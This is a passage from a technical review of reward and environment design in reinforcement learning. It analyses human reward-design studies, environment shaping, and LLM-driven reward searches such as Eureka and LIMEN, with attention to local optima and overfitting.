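A trip to the food succeeds only if the agent doesn't get thirsty on the way, which has a probability of 0.9⁹, or 39%. A successful trip takes about 29 steps:

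- Nine steps of walking and one of arriving hungry at the food earn 0.3 each, or 3 points.
- About ten steps without hunger follow. Nine earn 1 point each, and the last costs 0.35 because thirst has returned.
- Nine thirsty steps back to the water cost 9 points.

The total is about 2.7 points, whereas staying at the water for 29 steps earns 8.7. On the other 61% of trips, the agent turns back thirsty and unfed, losing about 4 points on average. Over time, the foraging agent loses about 0.08 points per step under P25's reward. Under the fitness function, it would gain about 0.23 per step, and the agent at the water would gain nothing. P25's reward therefore favours staying at the water over foraging, the opposite of what P25 wanted.

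Adding 1 to each number and halving the result gives [0, 0.65, 0.325, 1] without changing the best policy. This makes the mistake easier to see, because the agent gets 65% of the maximum reward for standing hungry at the water. The reward function that won the 2009 search, shifted so that its lowest number is 0, gives only 0.04 for this and at least 0.55 for any step when the agent is not hungry.

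Only 30% of participants commented on how rewards accumulate. One of them, P23, observed that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to collect points at the water instead of looking for food. P23's own reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], has this fault when the food is far away. A potential-based term would have avoided it by giving credit once, when thirst ends, and taking it back when thirst returns. Participants couldn't write such a term because they could assign numbers only to states, not to changes between states.

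The study's other main finding is that, of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 (68%) overfitted their rewards. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on all of each participant's rewards, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a submission as overfit if any of the participant's other rewards beat it by at least 20,000 on any of the three algorithms.

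This test is looser than the formal definition. It leaves out the participant's own algorithm and settings, so it doesn't show whether the submitted reward was better in the context where the participant worked. Someone who chose badly would count as having overfitted. The test is also hard to pass. If the three algorithms' rankings of the four rewards were unrelated, a submission would come first on all three by luck once in 64 times, although the 20,000 margin makes the test more lenient than that. When the team compared averages across the three algorithms instead, the overfitting count fell to 11 of 24, or 46%.

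P20 tried the reward [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031. The two rewards describe nearly the same task, since shifting and rescaling turns them into roughly [0, 0.18, 0, 1] and [0, 0.19, 0.10, 1]. But the numbers in the submitted reward are about a hundred times larger, so the failure more likely comes from how DDQN handles large rewards than from the task the reward describes.

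### Did the experts get stuck?

The study is the closest thing to a direct observation of people searching for reward functions by hand, particularly because robotics benchmarks seldom record how many versions their authors tried. But neither of its main results shows that a participant had run out of helpful edits, so neither is evidence of a local optimum in the design.

The participants did not search long enough to establish this. They could set each number between −1 and 1 in steps of 0.05, which gives about 2.8 million combinations before any overall scaling. At a minimum, a reasonable search would try the eight edits that move one number up or down by one step, but the average participant tried only about three new rewards after the first. They often changed the algorithm or its settings as well, so a drop in fitness did not necessarily mean that the new reward was worse.

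Time was a major constraint. On the researchers' machine, a full training run took about three minutes with DDQN, seven with PPO and eight and a half with A2C. In 55 minutes, a participant could have completed 17 runs with DDQN or six with A2C, but only by spending no time reading the instructions or thinking. Participants could cut runs short, but this gave them less evidence about each reward. The average of 4.1 attempts therefore looks much more like a search that ended early than one that had stopped improving.

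Some participants had also tried a better reward than the one they submitted. P28 submitted a reward that averaged 8,793 across the three algorithms after trying one that averaged 35,367. Perhaps the better reward did worse with P28's own settings, or a single run was misleading.

The habit of judging situations one at a time could still cause a real local optimum. P25's specification was probably one edit away from being right, since lowering *b* to −1 would have removed any advantage in staying at the water. But P25 believed that a hungry agent is better off without thirst, and a designer who considers only rewards consistent with this belief will never try that edit. The belief would then limit the available edits, as would a rule that only one weight may change at a time. A single hour is too short to show whether people keep such a belief after rewards based on it have failed several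 times.

Booth and colleagues released their data, so someone could test the submissions directly. Training agents ten times on each of the eight nearest neighbours of all 30 rewards would take 2,400 runs, or about five days with DDQN on one machine. The test would also need larger changes to the rewards, because a change of 0.05 may have too small an effect to measure.

### Choosing between two rewards

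If designers go wrong because they don't add up rewards over time, a tool that does the adding for them should help. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, tested such a tool on 11 practitioners using the 4 × 4 gridworld. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares a person's ranking of several behaviours with the ranking by return under a proposed reward:

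$$\sigma_{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

*P* is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and *Q* is the number in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The formula is again Kendall's τ, here applied to behaviours instead of rewards.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the coefficient with a self-driving car. The return is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten and otherwise drives safely has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car, while most people would prefer the car to stay parked. These four options form six pairs, and the two rankings agree on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

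In the study, participants received a ranking of 12 behaviours and repeatedly chose between two rewards, most taken or adapted from data released by Booth and colleagues. Each participant chose under three conditions: seeing only the rewards, seeing the coefficient as well, and seeing both the coefficient and a plot comparing the rankings. A choice counted as a success if learners trained on the chosen reward did better on the true fitness.

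| Information shown | Success rate | Workload (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.65 | 3.19 |
| Rewards and coefficient | 0.93 | 1.96 |
| Rewards, coefficient and plot | 0.95 | 1.83 |

Both improvements were statistically significant. Without the coefficient, more than half the participants did no better than guessing. Participants also took longer on average without it, but this difference was not significant, and the comparison leaves out the time a real expert would need to rank the behaviours. The ranking in the study came from the fitness function, so it contained no human errors. The benefit should be smaller when an expert ranks behaviours inconsistently. Choosing between two finished rewards is also easier than writing one.

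The choices should have been easy even without help. In 11 of the 12 pairs, only one of the two reward functions gave a positive value for being hungry but not thirsty. Agents trained on that function ended up eating on fewer than two of 200 steps, while agents trained on the other ate on 30 to 52.

At least one of these failures seems to be a local optimum of the policy rather than a misspecified reward. Under [−0.05, 0.2, 1.0, 1.0], staying at the water earns 0.2 per step. By the same calculation as for P25's reward, competent foraging earns about 0.28 per step even when the food is nine steps away, so the best policy is to forage. But early in training, an agent that forages might eat on six steps of an episode and be hungry and thirsty on 150, which earns about 7 points, while staying at the water earns 40. Training therefore favours staying at the water long before the agent can forage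 well enough to earn more that way.

The coefficient can reveal a trap of this kind because it compares mediocre behaviours as well as the best ones. But Muslimani and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling a reward leaves the coefficient unchanged, so P20 could not have used it to detect the problem with making the numbers a hundred times larger.

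## Hill climbing over robot training environments

In the gridworld studies, people could change four numbers, as well as the algorithm and its settings, but the world stayed the same. An engineer who trains a robot in simulation also decides what the policy observes, how its outputs drive the motors, where episodes start, what goals they set and when they end. Park and colleagues call this environment shaping, and treat the reward as one component among several. In their conference slides, they joke that the only optimiser for it is "graduate student descent". Hill climbing here means searching over whole environments by replacing one component at a time, and this search can get stuck at a local optimum.

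Park and colleagues distinguish modelling, which makes a simulated robot and its surroundings resemble the real ones, from shaping, which then changes the simulation to make learning easier. The trained policy is tested in an unshaped environment, so shaping that teaches the wrong behaviour should lower its score.

Their examples come from IsaacGymEnvs, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In one of them, AllegroHand, a robot hand turns an object to a target orientation. Park (2025), in *Towards Scalable Robot Learning without Physical Robots*, prints two versions of the code for such a hand's actions. In the unshaped version, the network's outputs go straight to the motors as torques. In the shaped version, each output sets a target angle for a joint, the code averages it with the previous target to smooth the motion, and a controller computes

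$$\text{torque} = 3 \times (\text{target} - \text{angle}) - 0.1 \times \text{joint speed}$$

This works like a damped spring that pulls the joint towards its target. Somebody also has to tune the two constants and the amount of smoothing.

The unshaped observations are the entire state of the simulator, including the position and motion of every body part and the forces on it. The shaped observations for ANYmal, the four-legged robot, include only the body's velocity measured in the robot's own frame of reference, the direction of gravity, the commanded velocity, the joint angles and speeds, and the previous action.

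An unshaped episode starts from one standard pose, has one goal and ends only at a time limit. Shaped episodes vary the starting pose. Random poses on rough ground would leave a robot's feet inside the terrain, so engineers start the robot on a flat patch and let it walk onto the rough ground. Shaped episodes also end early on failure, for example when the humanoid's torso drops too low or the hand drops the object.

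### Removing one component at a time

The table gives all the test scores from Park and colleagues' removal experiment. Each row shows the result of replacing one human-made component with its unshaped version.

| Component replaced | AllegroHand | Humanoid | ANYmal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
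| Early endings | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Varied starts | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| Varied goals | 141,155 | – | −2,516 |

Humanoid lost 31% of its score without the shaped reward and all of it without the shaped observations. Removing the shaped actions cut the score from 7,554 to 67. These actions are just scaled torques, so the drop seems to come from removing a multiplication. Without the scaling, the network's outputs were probably too small to move the body properly.

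Using a single goal raised the AllegroHand result from 38,777 to 141,155, but every policy was tested in the fully unshaped environment, which also has a single goal. The single-goal policy was therefore trained on exactly what the test measured, while the policy trained on varied goals spent much of its training on orientations that the test did not include. The single goal is the better design by the definition of fitness, but a hand trained on one orientation may be useless for any other, and this test would not show it. Testing both policies on a range of orientations would show how much generality the single-goal policy had lost, but Park and colleagues do not report such a test.

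In their own framework, they recommend building several sample environments, such as dishwashers loaded in different ways, using some to guide the design and keeping others for testing. A test with only one goal doesn't measure the ability to handle new ones.

But a closer match between training and test does not always raise the score. ANYmal's goal is a commanded velocity, and training on a single command lowered its score from −45 to −2,516, about as much as removing the shaped reward did. Perhaps the varied commands included easier ones that helped the robot start learning. For AllegroHand, the closer match is still the most likely explanation for the higher score, because the policy trained on varied goals had already learned to score well.

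The table also shows whether each human-made environment is a local optimum when the only edit is to remove one component's shaping. The Humanoid environment is one, since all five removals lower the score. The AllegroHand environment is not, because fixing the goal raises the score. The ANYmal environment scores lower than two of its neighbours, but only by 2 and 28 points, whereas failures lower the score by about 2,500. The table gives no spread between runs, so these two differences may be noise.

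### Mapping the local optima

Park and colleagues also considered a search that starts from an unshaped environment. They assumed an oracle that supplies the human-made version of any component on request, so the search doesn't have to design any itself. The search optimises the observations, then the actions, then the reward, and repeats this cycle until no single change raises the test score.

Their maps also include starting states, goals and termination. If each of the six components is either shaped or unshaped, there are 64 possible environments, and each has six neighbours that differ from it in one component. Humanoid has no varied goals to remove, which leaves five components and 32 environments.

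All three maps contain several local optima, and at some of them the climb stops below the best score. According to Park and colleagues, the optima differ from one another in at least two components and sometimes in as many as four. They must differ in at least two because, if two optima with different scores differed in only one component, the climb would move from the worse to the better. A designer stuck at one of these optima may have the wrong version of four components, and correcting any one of them first brings no improvement.

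Two helpful changes can each fail when made alone. Suppose a walking robot loses 1 point for every step on which it misses its commanded speed, and episodes last 1,000 steps. An engineer then changes the environment to end an episode when the robot falls. A competent walker needs 50 steps to get up to speed, so it loses 50 points, but a robot that falls after 20 steps loses only 20. The reward is now misspecified, because falling is the best policy.

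Suppose the engineer stops ending episodes when the robot falls and instead gives it 1 point for every step at the right speed. The robot no longer gains by falling, but an untrained robot falls within a second and spends the rest of each episode on the ground, where it learns little about walking. If the engineer gives these points and also ends each episode at a fall, a robot that falls loses all the points it could still have earned, and training concentrates on the time it spends upright. An engineer who tests the two changes separately would reject both, even though they help when combined.

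Park and colleagues do not explain what causes each of their optima, so it is unclear how many arise in this way. Their experiment also provides little evidence about fine-tuning rewards, because the search only chooses between a finished human-made reward and the bare task measure. It never changes a weight, rewrites a term or adds a new one. A single edit might greatly improve a reward that looks stuck on these maps, and one that looks good might still be poor compared with others of its kind.

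The human-made components probably also depend on one another more than independently designed ones would. Engineers tuned ANYmal's shaped reward with the shaped observations and actions already in place, or at least alongside them. If that reward works badly with raw observations, a different one might work better, but the oracle includes only one shaped reward.

Noise could add some false optima. If the 64 scores were random and unrelated, each environment would have a one in seven chance of beating all six of its neighbours, and the map would contain about nine local optima. The real maps are not random, because many single removals had effects far too large for noise to explain. But noise may account for optima that beat their neighbours by only a few points.

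### Using Eureka beyond the reward

An oracle is hypothetical, so Park and colleagues also tested a real search method, Eureka, in which a language model writes candidate code and revises the best candidates after training. They used it to search over different components of the ANYmal environment and kept the human-made versions of the rest. Each search used GPT-4 and ran for five rounds of 16 candidates.

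The score was $e^{-d}$, where *d* is the distance between the robot's motion and the command, so perfect tracking scores 1. The human design scored 0.973.

| Components searched | Score |
|---|---|
| Reward | 0.986 |
| Observations | 0.967 |
| Actions | 0.982 |
| Reward and observations | 0.196 |
| Reward and actions | 0.536 |
| Reward, observations and actions | no working code |

The three single searches roughly matched the human design. A constant error of 0.027 would give the human design's score, and a constant error of 0.014 would give the searched reward's score, which is a small difference. The joint searches did far worse. Their scores of 0.536 and 0.196 correspond to errors of 0.62 and 1.63, respectively.

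Good joint designs exist. The searched reward scored 0.986 with the human-made observations, and a joint search could in principle write both. However, the joint search found nothing nearly as good in 80 attempts.

One likely reason is that both parts have to work at once. Suppose one in five of the model's rewards and one in five of its observation programs are usable. A first round of 16 rewards has a 3% chance of containing none that are usable. If each candidate needs both parts and they succeed independently, only one in 25 is usable, and the chance that the first round fails rises to 52%. When it fails, the next round has little to build on. A low score also doesn't show which part failed, so the model may rewrite the one that worked.

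This is weaker evidence of a local optimum than the maps are, because the table gives one score for each combination and five rounds may have been too few.

The results still imply a limit on what a search over rewards alone can achieve. Such a search looks for the best reward in an environment where people have already chosen the observations, the actions, and how episodes start and end. If the robot arm's observations left out the cube's position, no reward for lifting the cube, however large, would supply that information. Even a search that found the best possible reward could remain at a local optimum of the whole environment, because improving the environment further would require changing something other than the reward.

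A reward search can also succeed partly because of work people have already done on the environment. ANYmal's hand-shaped observations and actions help any reasonable reward, whether a person or a language model writes it. The score of 0.986 therefore shows that Eureka can write a reward for a finished environment, but not that it can build the environment itself.

### LIMEN: searching observations and rewards together

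*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) returns to the problem of designing observations and rewards together, using a search called LIMEN. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes each candidate as two short programs, one that turns the simulator's state into observations and one that computes the reward. PPO then trains three policies on the candidate, and their average success rate is its fitness.

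LIMEN stores candidates in a grid, using a method called MAP-Elites. One axis is the number of observations, in ranges such as 1–50 and 51–100, and the other is the length of the reward code. A new candidate competes only with others in the same cell. Suppose the best design so far has 40 observations and succeeds 30% of the time. A hill climber that keeps only the best design would discard a new one with 200 observations and a 10% success rate, but the grid keeps it in a separate cell, and it may later lead to something better.

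The search also divides the archive into "islands", groups of designs that develop separately and occasionally pass their best candidate to a neighbour. To choose a design to revise, LIMEN draws from the whole archive 70% of the time, favouring high scores, and otherwise from a single island, where every design is equally likely to be picked. The prompt includes the chosen design, the best designs so far, some designs from other cells, and recent failures with their error messages. LIMEN instructs the model to restructure the chosen design if it never succeeds, and to simplify it if it succeeds more than 90% of the time.

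A run produces only 30 candidates, which typically occupy 15 to 20 cells. With two or fewer candidates per occupied cell on average, competition is low and the archive keeps most of them. The preference for revising high-scoring candidates probably drives the search.

Jaswal and colleagues tested LIMEN on five tasks. In three gridworlds, the agent had to pick up an object (Easy), put one object next to another (Medium), or do this across four rooms with an object that changes when the agent picks it up (Hard). In the other two tasks, a four-legged Go1 robot had to withstand pushes without drifting more than 10 cm on average, and a Panda arm had to follow a moving target to within 2 cm. They retrained each winning design ten times, which gave success rates of 99% on both Easy and Medium, 85% on Hard, 48% on Go1 and 45% on Panda.

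They also ran the search on one component at a time. When they searched only the reward and kept the default observations, the best reward reached 19% on Medium and 1% on Hard. The paper's later analysis gives 2% and 4%, but both pairs are far below the joint search's results. On Panda, searching only the observations gave 0%. Each narrower search did very poorly on at least one task, while the joint search made some progress on every task.

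On Panda, however, searching over the reward alone reached 70%, compared with 45% for the joint search over the reward and observations. Both searches had 30 candidates, and the joint search could have kept the raw observations and changed only the reward. As on ANYmal, the wider search missed a better available design, though by a much smaller margin. Jaswal and colleagues attribute this to the complicated observations that the model wrote, and suggest penalising the number of observations.

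The estimates for Panda are also noisy. The same joint design scored 67% over three training runs during the search, 45% over ten new ones, and 54% over another five. The first figure is probably too high, because picking the best of 30 noisy averages favours lucky ones. Retraining the design corrects for that luck, but not for whether the search happened to find a good design, and the main results come from one search per task.

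Of five searches on Hard, two found designs with success rates of 76% and 69%, and three stalled below 10%. The average was therefore below 35%, although all five searches did well on Easy and Medium. The main result of 85% comes from retraining the 76% design for longer.

The three stalled searches are stronger evidence of a local optimum of the design than the ANYmal experiment, because the other two searches prove that better designs existed for the same learner and task. But 30 candidates is a small number, and the stalled searches may have been on a plateau rather than at an optimum. When nearly every policy fails, the model can tell almost nothing from the success rate about which edits are helping, much as the stacking score did not reflect the progress of Popov and colleagues' robot arm.

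Feedback between rounds clearly helped. When the researchers instead drew 30 independent designs from the model for each task, the average success rate was about 2% on Medium, 1% on Hard, 11% on Panda and 22% on Go1, and even the best of these designs did far worse than LIMEN's. The researchers did not compare the archive with a search that keeps only the best design, so the archive's contribution is unknown.

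One improvement on Go1 came from changing the structure of the reward. An early version multiplied the reward for staying in place by how upright the robot was, so a tilted robot gained little from moving back. A later version removed this condition and paid

$$4\,(0.3\,e^{-d} + 0.4\,e^{-5d} + 0.3\,e^{-20d})$$

where *d* is the distance from the starting point in metres. This gives about 0.45 at one metre, 2.2 at 10 cm and 4 at the starting point, so the robot has a reason to return from far away and another to stop precisely. Success rose from 32% to 55%. The new version also changed the observations, however, so the gain may not come from the reward alone. Such restructuring may be unusual, as *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that later rounds of reward search mostly adjust coefficients.

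Some of LIMEN's success comes from giving the policy more information. The default gridworld observation shows a 7 × 7 area around the agent. On Medium, the observation found by the search gives the positions of both objects anywhere in the grid and the nearest free cell beside the target. The Go1 policy receives the force of the current push, and the Panda policy receives future positions of the target. Jaswal and colleagues acknowledge that this information may not be available outside a simulator. A robot that had to estimate it from its sensors would face a harder task.

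It is therefore too early to say that LIMEN overcomes the failure on ANYmal, because Jaswal and colleagues did not test it on that robot or compare it with a complete human-made environment. They also used a much newer language model than GPT-4, and that model, rather than the archive, could explain the improvement. Running both search methods on ANYmal with the same model and the same number of trained policies would distinguish between these explanations. Even then, LIMEN could change only the observations and the reward, while some of the optima Park and colleagues mapped differ in four components.

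## Eureka: a language model that rewrites reward code

Ma and colleagues built Eureka to search over reward functions alone. In 2023 they tested it on 29 simulated robot tasks, with GPT-4 as the language model. They changed only the reward and kept each benchmark's original training environment and PPO settings. A Eureka reward that beat the reference reward was therefore better for that environment and those settings, at least by the fitness function used to compare them. Park and colleagues later extended Eureka beyond reward search.

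### One search, step by step

GPT-4 receives a short description of the task, such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and the part of the environment's source code that computes the observations. A script extracts this code, which contains the available quantities (torso height, joint angles, contact forces) and their variable names. The prompt does not include the reference reward. GPT-4 must write a Python function that returns the total reward and each of its terms. The prompt also includes general advice, the same for every task, such as keeping a term within a fixed range by passing it through an exponential.

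A search then goes through this cycle five times:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate rewards, each independently from the same prompt.
2. PPO trains one policy on each candidate whose code runs.
3. The fitness function scores the policies, and the candidate with the highest score becomes the parent of the next round.
4. A script reports on the parent's training. It lists the value of every reward term, and of the fitness, at about ten points during training, with the maximum, mean and minimum of each. The parent's code and this report go into the next prompt.

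Ma and colleagues call the report "reward reflection", and their prompt includes instructions for interpreting it. If the success rate stays near zero, the model must rewrite the entire reward. If a term hardly changes during training, PPO is failing to improve it, so the model should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one term is much larger than the others, the model should shrink it.

Eureka writes 16 candidate reward programs at once, partly to protect against bugs. If each program had only a 25% chance of running, all 16 would fail about 1% of the time. In practice, at least one program ran in every first round.

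After the last round, Eureka returns the candidate with the highest score from any round. Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches per task and used the best result, training as many as 400 policies per task. They then trained five new policies on the final reward and averaged their scores, so a reward that had scored highest because of one lucky training run would lose some of its advantage.

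### One reward through its edits

Ma and colleagues show the kinds of edit GPT-4 makes by printing a reward for a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation, along with the changes made to that reward during a search. In the table, δ is 0 when the object matches the target and grows as it turns away, *d* is the distance in metres from the object to the nearest fingertip, and ω is the object's turning speed.

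| Part of the reward | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | $e^{-20\delta}$ | $e^{-30\delta}$ |
| Distance | $d$ | $e^{-10d}$ |
| Spin penalty | none | $e^{-5(\omega-0.5)}$ when ω is above 0.5 |
| Weights | 1 and 1 | 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 |

The first edit changes a constant in the rotation term. The term's value for an object 30° from the target falls from 0.71 to 0.60, while its value at the target stays at 1, so closing the last 30° now raises the term by 0.40 instead of 0.29. However, the new term gives weaker guidance far from the target, since its value at 90° falls from 0.05 to 0.01.

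The second edit changes the form of a term and corrects a mistake. The first version added the distance itself to the reward, so it rewarded the hand for keeping its fingers away from the object. The new term is 1 at contact and 0.37 at 10 cm. No positive weight on *d* could have fixed this mistake, so a designer who only adjusted the sizes of the weights would still have had a bad term.

The third edit adds a penalty for turning the object too fast, but the penalty shrinks as the speed rises above the threshold of 0.5. It is 1 just above the threshold, 0.08 at a speed of 1, and below 0.01 at 1.5, so it penalizes slow turning but barely affects fast spinning.

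A penalty with the same shape appears in an example from ShadowHand, where a more complex hand also turns an object. The best first-round reward had only a rotation term and scored 9.29 consecutive successes. GPT-4 described that term as mostly adequate and added what it called a penalty for large angular velocities, although the penalty almost vanishes at high speeds. The new reward scored 10.43. Eureka selects candidates by the score of the trained policy, so a mistaken explanation does no harm as long as the reward works. But a 12% difference between two single runs may be luck, in which case the search has added a useless term and will build on it.

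The report was more clearly useful in a search on the Humanoid task. One term in an early reward was zero throughout training, and GPT-4 removed it. The revised reward used $e^{v} + e^{h}$, where *v* is forward speed and *h* is torso height. In the next report, the speed term climbed from 1 to more than 200 while the height term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 changed the two terms to $e^{v/5}$ and $e^{h/10}$ and added a penalty for effort. Before the edit, a small gain in speed (in metres per second) raised the reward about 60 times as much as a numerically equal gain in height (in metres). Afterwards, the ratio was four or five. Fitness rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

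### What could free a stuck design

GPT-4 can change a constant, a formula and all the weights in one step, so it can escape the trap in the two-weight table, which only required changing both weights together. The instruction to rewrite everything when success stays near zero works like a restart inside the search.

A comparison with an older method, Language to Rewards (L2R), suggests that this freedom matters even before any revision. In L2R, the language model can only combine terms that people have written and set their parameters. Ma and colleagues gave L2R an advantage by building most of those terms from parts of the reference rewards. L2R kept up with Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole but fell far behind on harder ones. It already scored lower after Eureka's first round, when each method had tried 16 rewards.

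Parallel sampling raises the chance of finding a rare improvement. If one rewrite in 20 is better than the parent, 16 attempts find at least one improvement 56% of the time. Restarts similarly raise the chance that at least one search succeeds. Two of LIMEN's five searches on its hardest gridworld found a good design. At that rate, five independent searches would all fail only about 8% of the time.

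Eureka's report on each reward term helps most when the fitness score is flat. Popov and colleagues' arm scored near zero on stacking while it learned to grasp, and a report like Eureka's would have shown the grasping term rising.

Eureka also differs from a hill climber because it builds each new round on the best candidate from the previous round, even if an earlier candidate scored higher. Suppose the best reward in round 2 scores 0.60 and the best in round 3 scores 0.50. Round 4 builds on the reward that scored 0.50, and Eureka keeps the one that scored 0.60 only as a possible final answer. The search can therefore pass through a worse design on the way to a better one, which a strict hill climber never does.

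This rule also limits the effect of noise. The score of 0.60 came from a single training run, and the reward might average only 0.45 over many runs. If the search always returned to its highest-scoring reward, one lucky run could determine the parent for all the remaining rounds. But the rule may also move the search away from a reward that really was good. Ma and colleagues do not present the rule as a way out of local optima, and its practical effect may be small, since *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found no clear benefit from always building on the best reward so far instead.

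### What keeps the search greedy

Eureka keeps one candidate per round as the parent of the next and discards the other 15. If a candidate has an excellent term for gripping a cup but a faulty one for lifting it, its policy scores near zero, and the gripping term is lost unless the model happens to write it again. Eureka cannot combine one candidate's gripping term with another's lifting term.

To save space, the prompt contains only the latest parent and its report, so GPT-4 has no record of an edit that failed two rounds earlier. Ma and colleagues describe the process as Markovian, meaning that each step depends only on the one before, and found that this worked well in practice. However, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* later tested 30 design choices, and showing the model four previous turns was one of only four that clearly helped.

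Five rounds also allow only four revisions of the first draft. A search that moves to a worse design in round 3 has two rounds left to find a design better than the one it abandoned.

Finally, the report contains only numbers, so GPT-4 would receive the same report for a humanoid that hops and one that runs if they had the same speed and torso height. *RDA* (2026) describes a search in which a model also examines images of the trained policy and judges which parts of the task the policy has completed.

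### The results of 2023

Nine of the 29 tasks came from Isaac Gym, including ANYmal, Humanoid and a robot arm that opens a cabinet. The other 20 came from a collection called Dexterity, in which a pair of simulated hands throws objects, opens bottles, pours from a kettle and so on. Ma and colleagues claimed that Eureka beat the human rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%.

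The first figure seems to include ties. According to the results section, Eureka matched or exceeded the human reward on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%, so the number of outright wins may be lower.

The second figure depends on how the scores are scaled:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{Eureka} - \text{sparse}}{|\text{human} - \text{sparse}|}$$

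Each word in the formula stands for the fitness of policies trained on that reward, and the sparse reward is the fitness function itself. A score of 0 means Eureka did no better than the sparse reward. A score of 1 means it equalled the human reward, provided the human reward beats the sparse one. Because a few scores were extremely high, Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. For example, one Eureka reward for opening the cabinet scored 11.98, which would count as 3. An average of 1.52 could therefore come from modest gains on many tasks, or from about eight tasks at the upper limit and 21 where Eureka tied with the human reward.

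The comparison also favoured Eureka because it used the fitness function that decided the result to select from up to 400 policies. But the benchmark designers had tuned PPO's settings to work with the human rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage.

To show that revision helps, Ma and colleagues plotted the best reward found so far after each round, and the curve rose past the human level on both collections. A running best can't fall, so the rise alone is weak evidence that revision helps. A better test kept the number of candidates the same and compared the best of 32 rewards drawn in one round, without revision, with Eureka's best after two rounds of 16. The single round did worse on both collections.

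This test is too limited to support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that evolution is "indispensable". It covers only two of the five rounds and doesn't include a single round of 80 candidates, the number in a full search. The difference may also depend on the model and the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) compared revision with choosing the best of three first attempts in three gridworlds, but ten runs of each method were too few to establish a difference in any gridworld.

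Another experiment removed the individual terms from the report, leaving only the fitness values. On the Isaac Gym tasks, this lowered the average normalised score by 28.6%, and the loss was larger on the more complex robots. For this experiment, Ma and colleagues averaged over the restarts instead of taking the best one, which better represents a typical search. The result supports the idea that the model makes better edits when the report shows which term is failing. It doesn't show whether searches without that information got stuck or improved more slowly.

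Eureka's scores fell when GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4, but they still matched or exceeded those of the human-written rewards on most Isaac Gym tasks.

The best-known result is a simulated hand that spins a pen. Ma and colleagues first had Eureka write a reward for turning the pen to random orientations and trained a policy on it. They then trained the same policy further, with the same reward, on a fixed sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. The hand learned to spin the pen for many cycles in a row. Neither the first-stage policy alone nor a policy trained from scratch on the sequence could complete one cycle.

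The reward was the same in every case, so training from scratch failed because of the learner, which was probably stuck on a plateau or in a local optimum of the policy. The curriculum got past this, much as starting with the brick already in the gripper had for Popov and colleagues. These results don't show whether a person could have written a reward that worked equally well, but training with the human-written reward for turning a cube under the same curriculum would be a simple way to find out.

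### Starting from the human reward

Two of the results bear more directly on hand design. In the first, Ma and colleagues replaced Eureka's first round with the human-written reward and let Eureka revise it on several Dexterity tasks. The human reward had previously scored higher than Eureka's on some of these tasks and lower on others. On every one, starting from the human reward led to a higher score than either the human reward alone or Eureka's search from scratch.

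One of the tasks is to hold a kettle in the right hand and a bucket in the left and bring the kettle's spout to the bucket. The human reward is

$$1 + \text{pour} - R - L$$

where *R* is the total distance from the five right fingertips to the kettle's handle and *L* is the same for the left hand and the bucket. The pouring term is 0.5 − 2*D*, with *D* the distance from the spout to the bucket, but it applies only when *R* and *L* are both below 0.7. Otherwise it is zero.

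This condition can create a local optimum in the human reward. Suppose the spout is 40 cm from the bucket, the right hand is in place and *L* is 0.85. Moving the left hand until *L* is 0.69 adds 0.16 to the reward, but it also switches on the pouring term, which is −0.3 at that distance. The reward is therefore higher if the hand stays just outside the limit. In the training report for this reward, *R* averaged about 0.4 and *L* mostly stayed between 0.8 and 0.9, as it would if the policy were stuck at such an optimum.

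GPT-4's revision flattened the two distance terms, changed the pouring term to 1 − 2*D* and multiplied it by 5. With the spout at 40 cm, switching on the pouring term adds 1 instead of subtracting 0.3. The success rate was 0.11 with the human reward and 0.91 with the revised one.

In CatchUnderarm, a task where one hand throws an object to the other, success rose from 0.33 to 0.64. GPT-4's code multiplies out to nearly the same formula as the original, although the two versions look quite different. Here *d* is the distance from the object to the target and θ is the angle between the object's orientation and the target orientation.

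$$\text{human: } e^{-10d - 0.2\theta} \qquad\qquad \text{Eureka: } e^{-12.5d - 0.1\theta}$$

The edit changes only two constants. GPT-4 intended to make the reward more sensitive to rotation, but it halved that sensitivity. This was probably harmless or even useful, because the fitness function for this task checks only the object's position. The human author rewarded orientation, and so may have wanted something the fitness function doesn't measure.

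These results prove that the human rewards could be improved, but not that their designers were stuck, which would require that none of the edits they would have tried raised the fitness. Changing two constants is a routine edit for designers. In the kettle task, changing 0.5 to 1 in the pouring term would by itself have removed the trap at 40 cm. The designers may have tried such edits and seen no gain, or they may have stopped once each of their 20 tasks had a reward that trained reasonably well.

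The human-written reward code reveals little about how its designers developed it. Ma and colleagues point out that the human reward for another Dexterity task, PushBlock, contains many terms that its author had disabled, which suggests some trial and error. The code doesn't show how many versions came before or whether the last few edits had stopped helping. A direct test would be to apply each of GPT-4's changes separately to the human reward and train several policies on each version. If one change alone raised success in the kettle task well above 0.11, the human reward was not a local optimum for a designer willing to make that change.

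Another explanation, from Ma and colleagues, is that people know which quantities belong in a reward but are worse at combining them. Both examples fit this explanation, since GPT-4 used the same quantities as the human authors and changed only the formulas.

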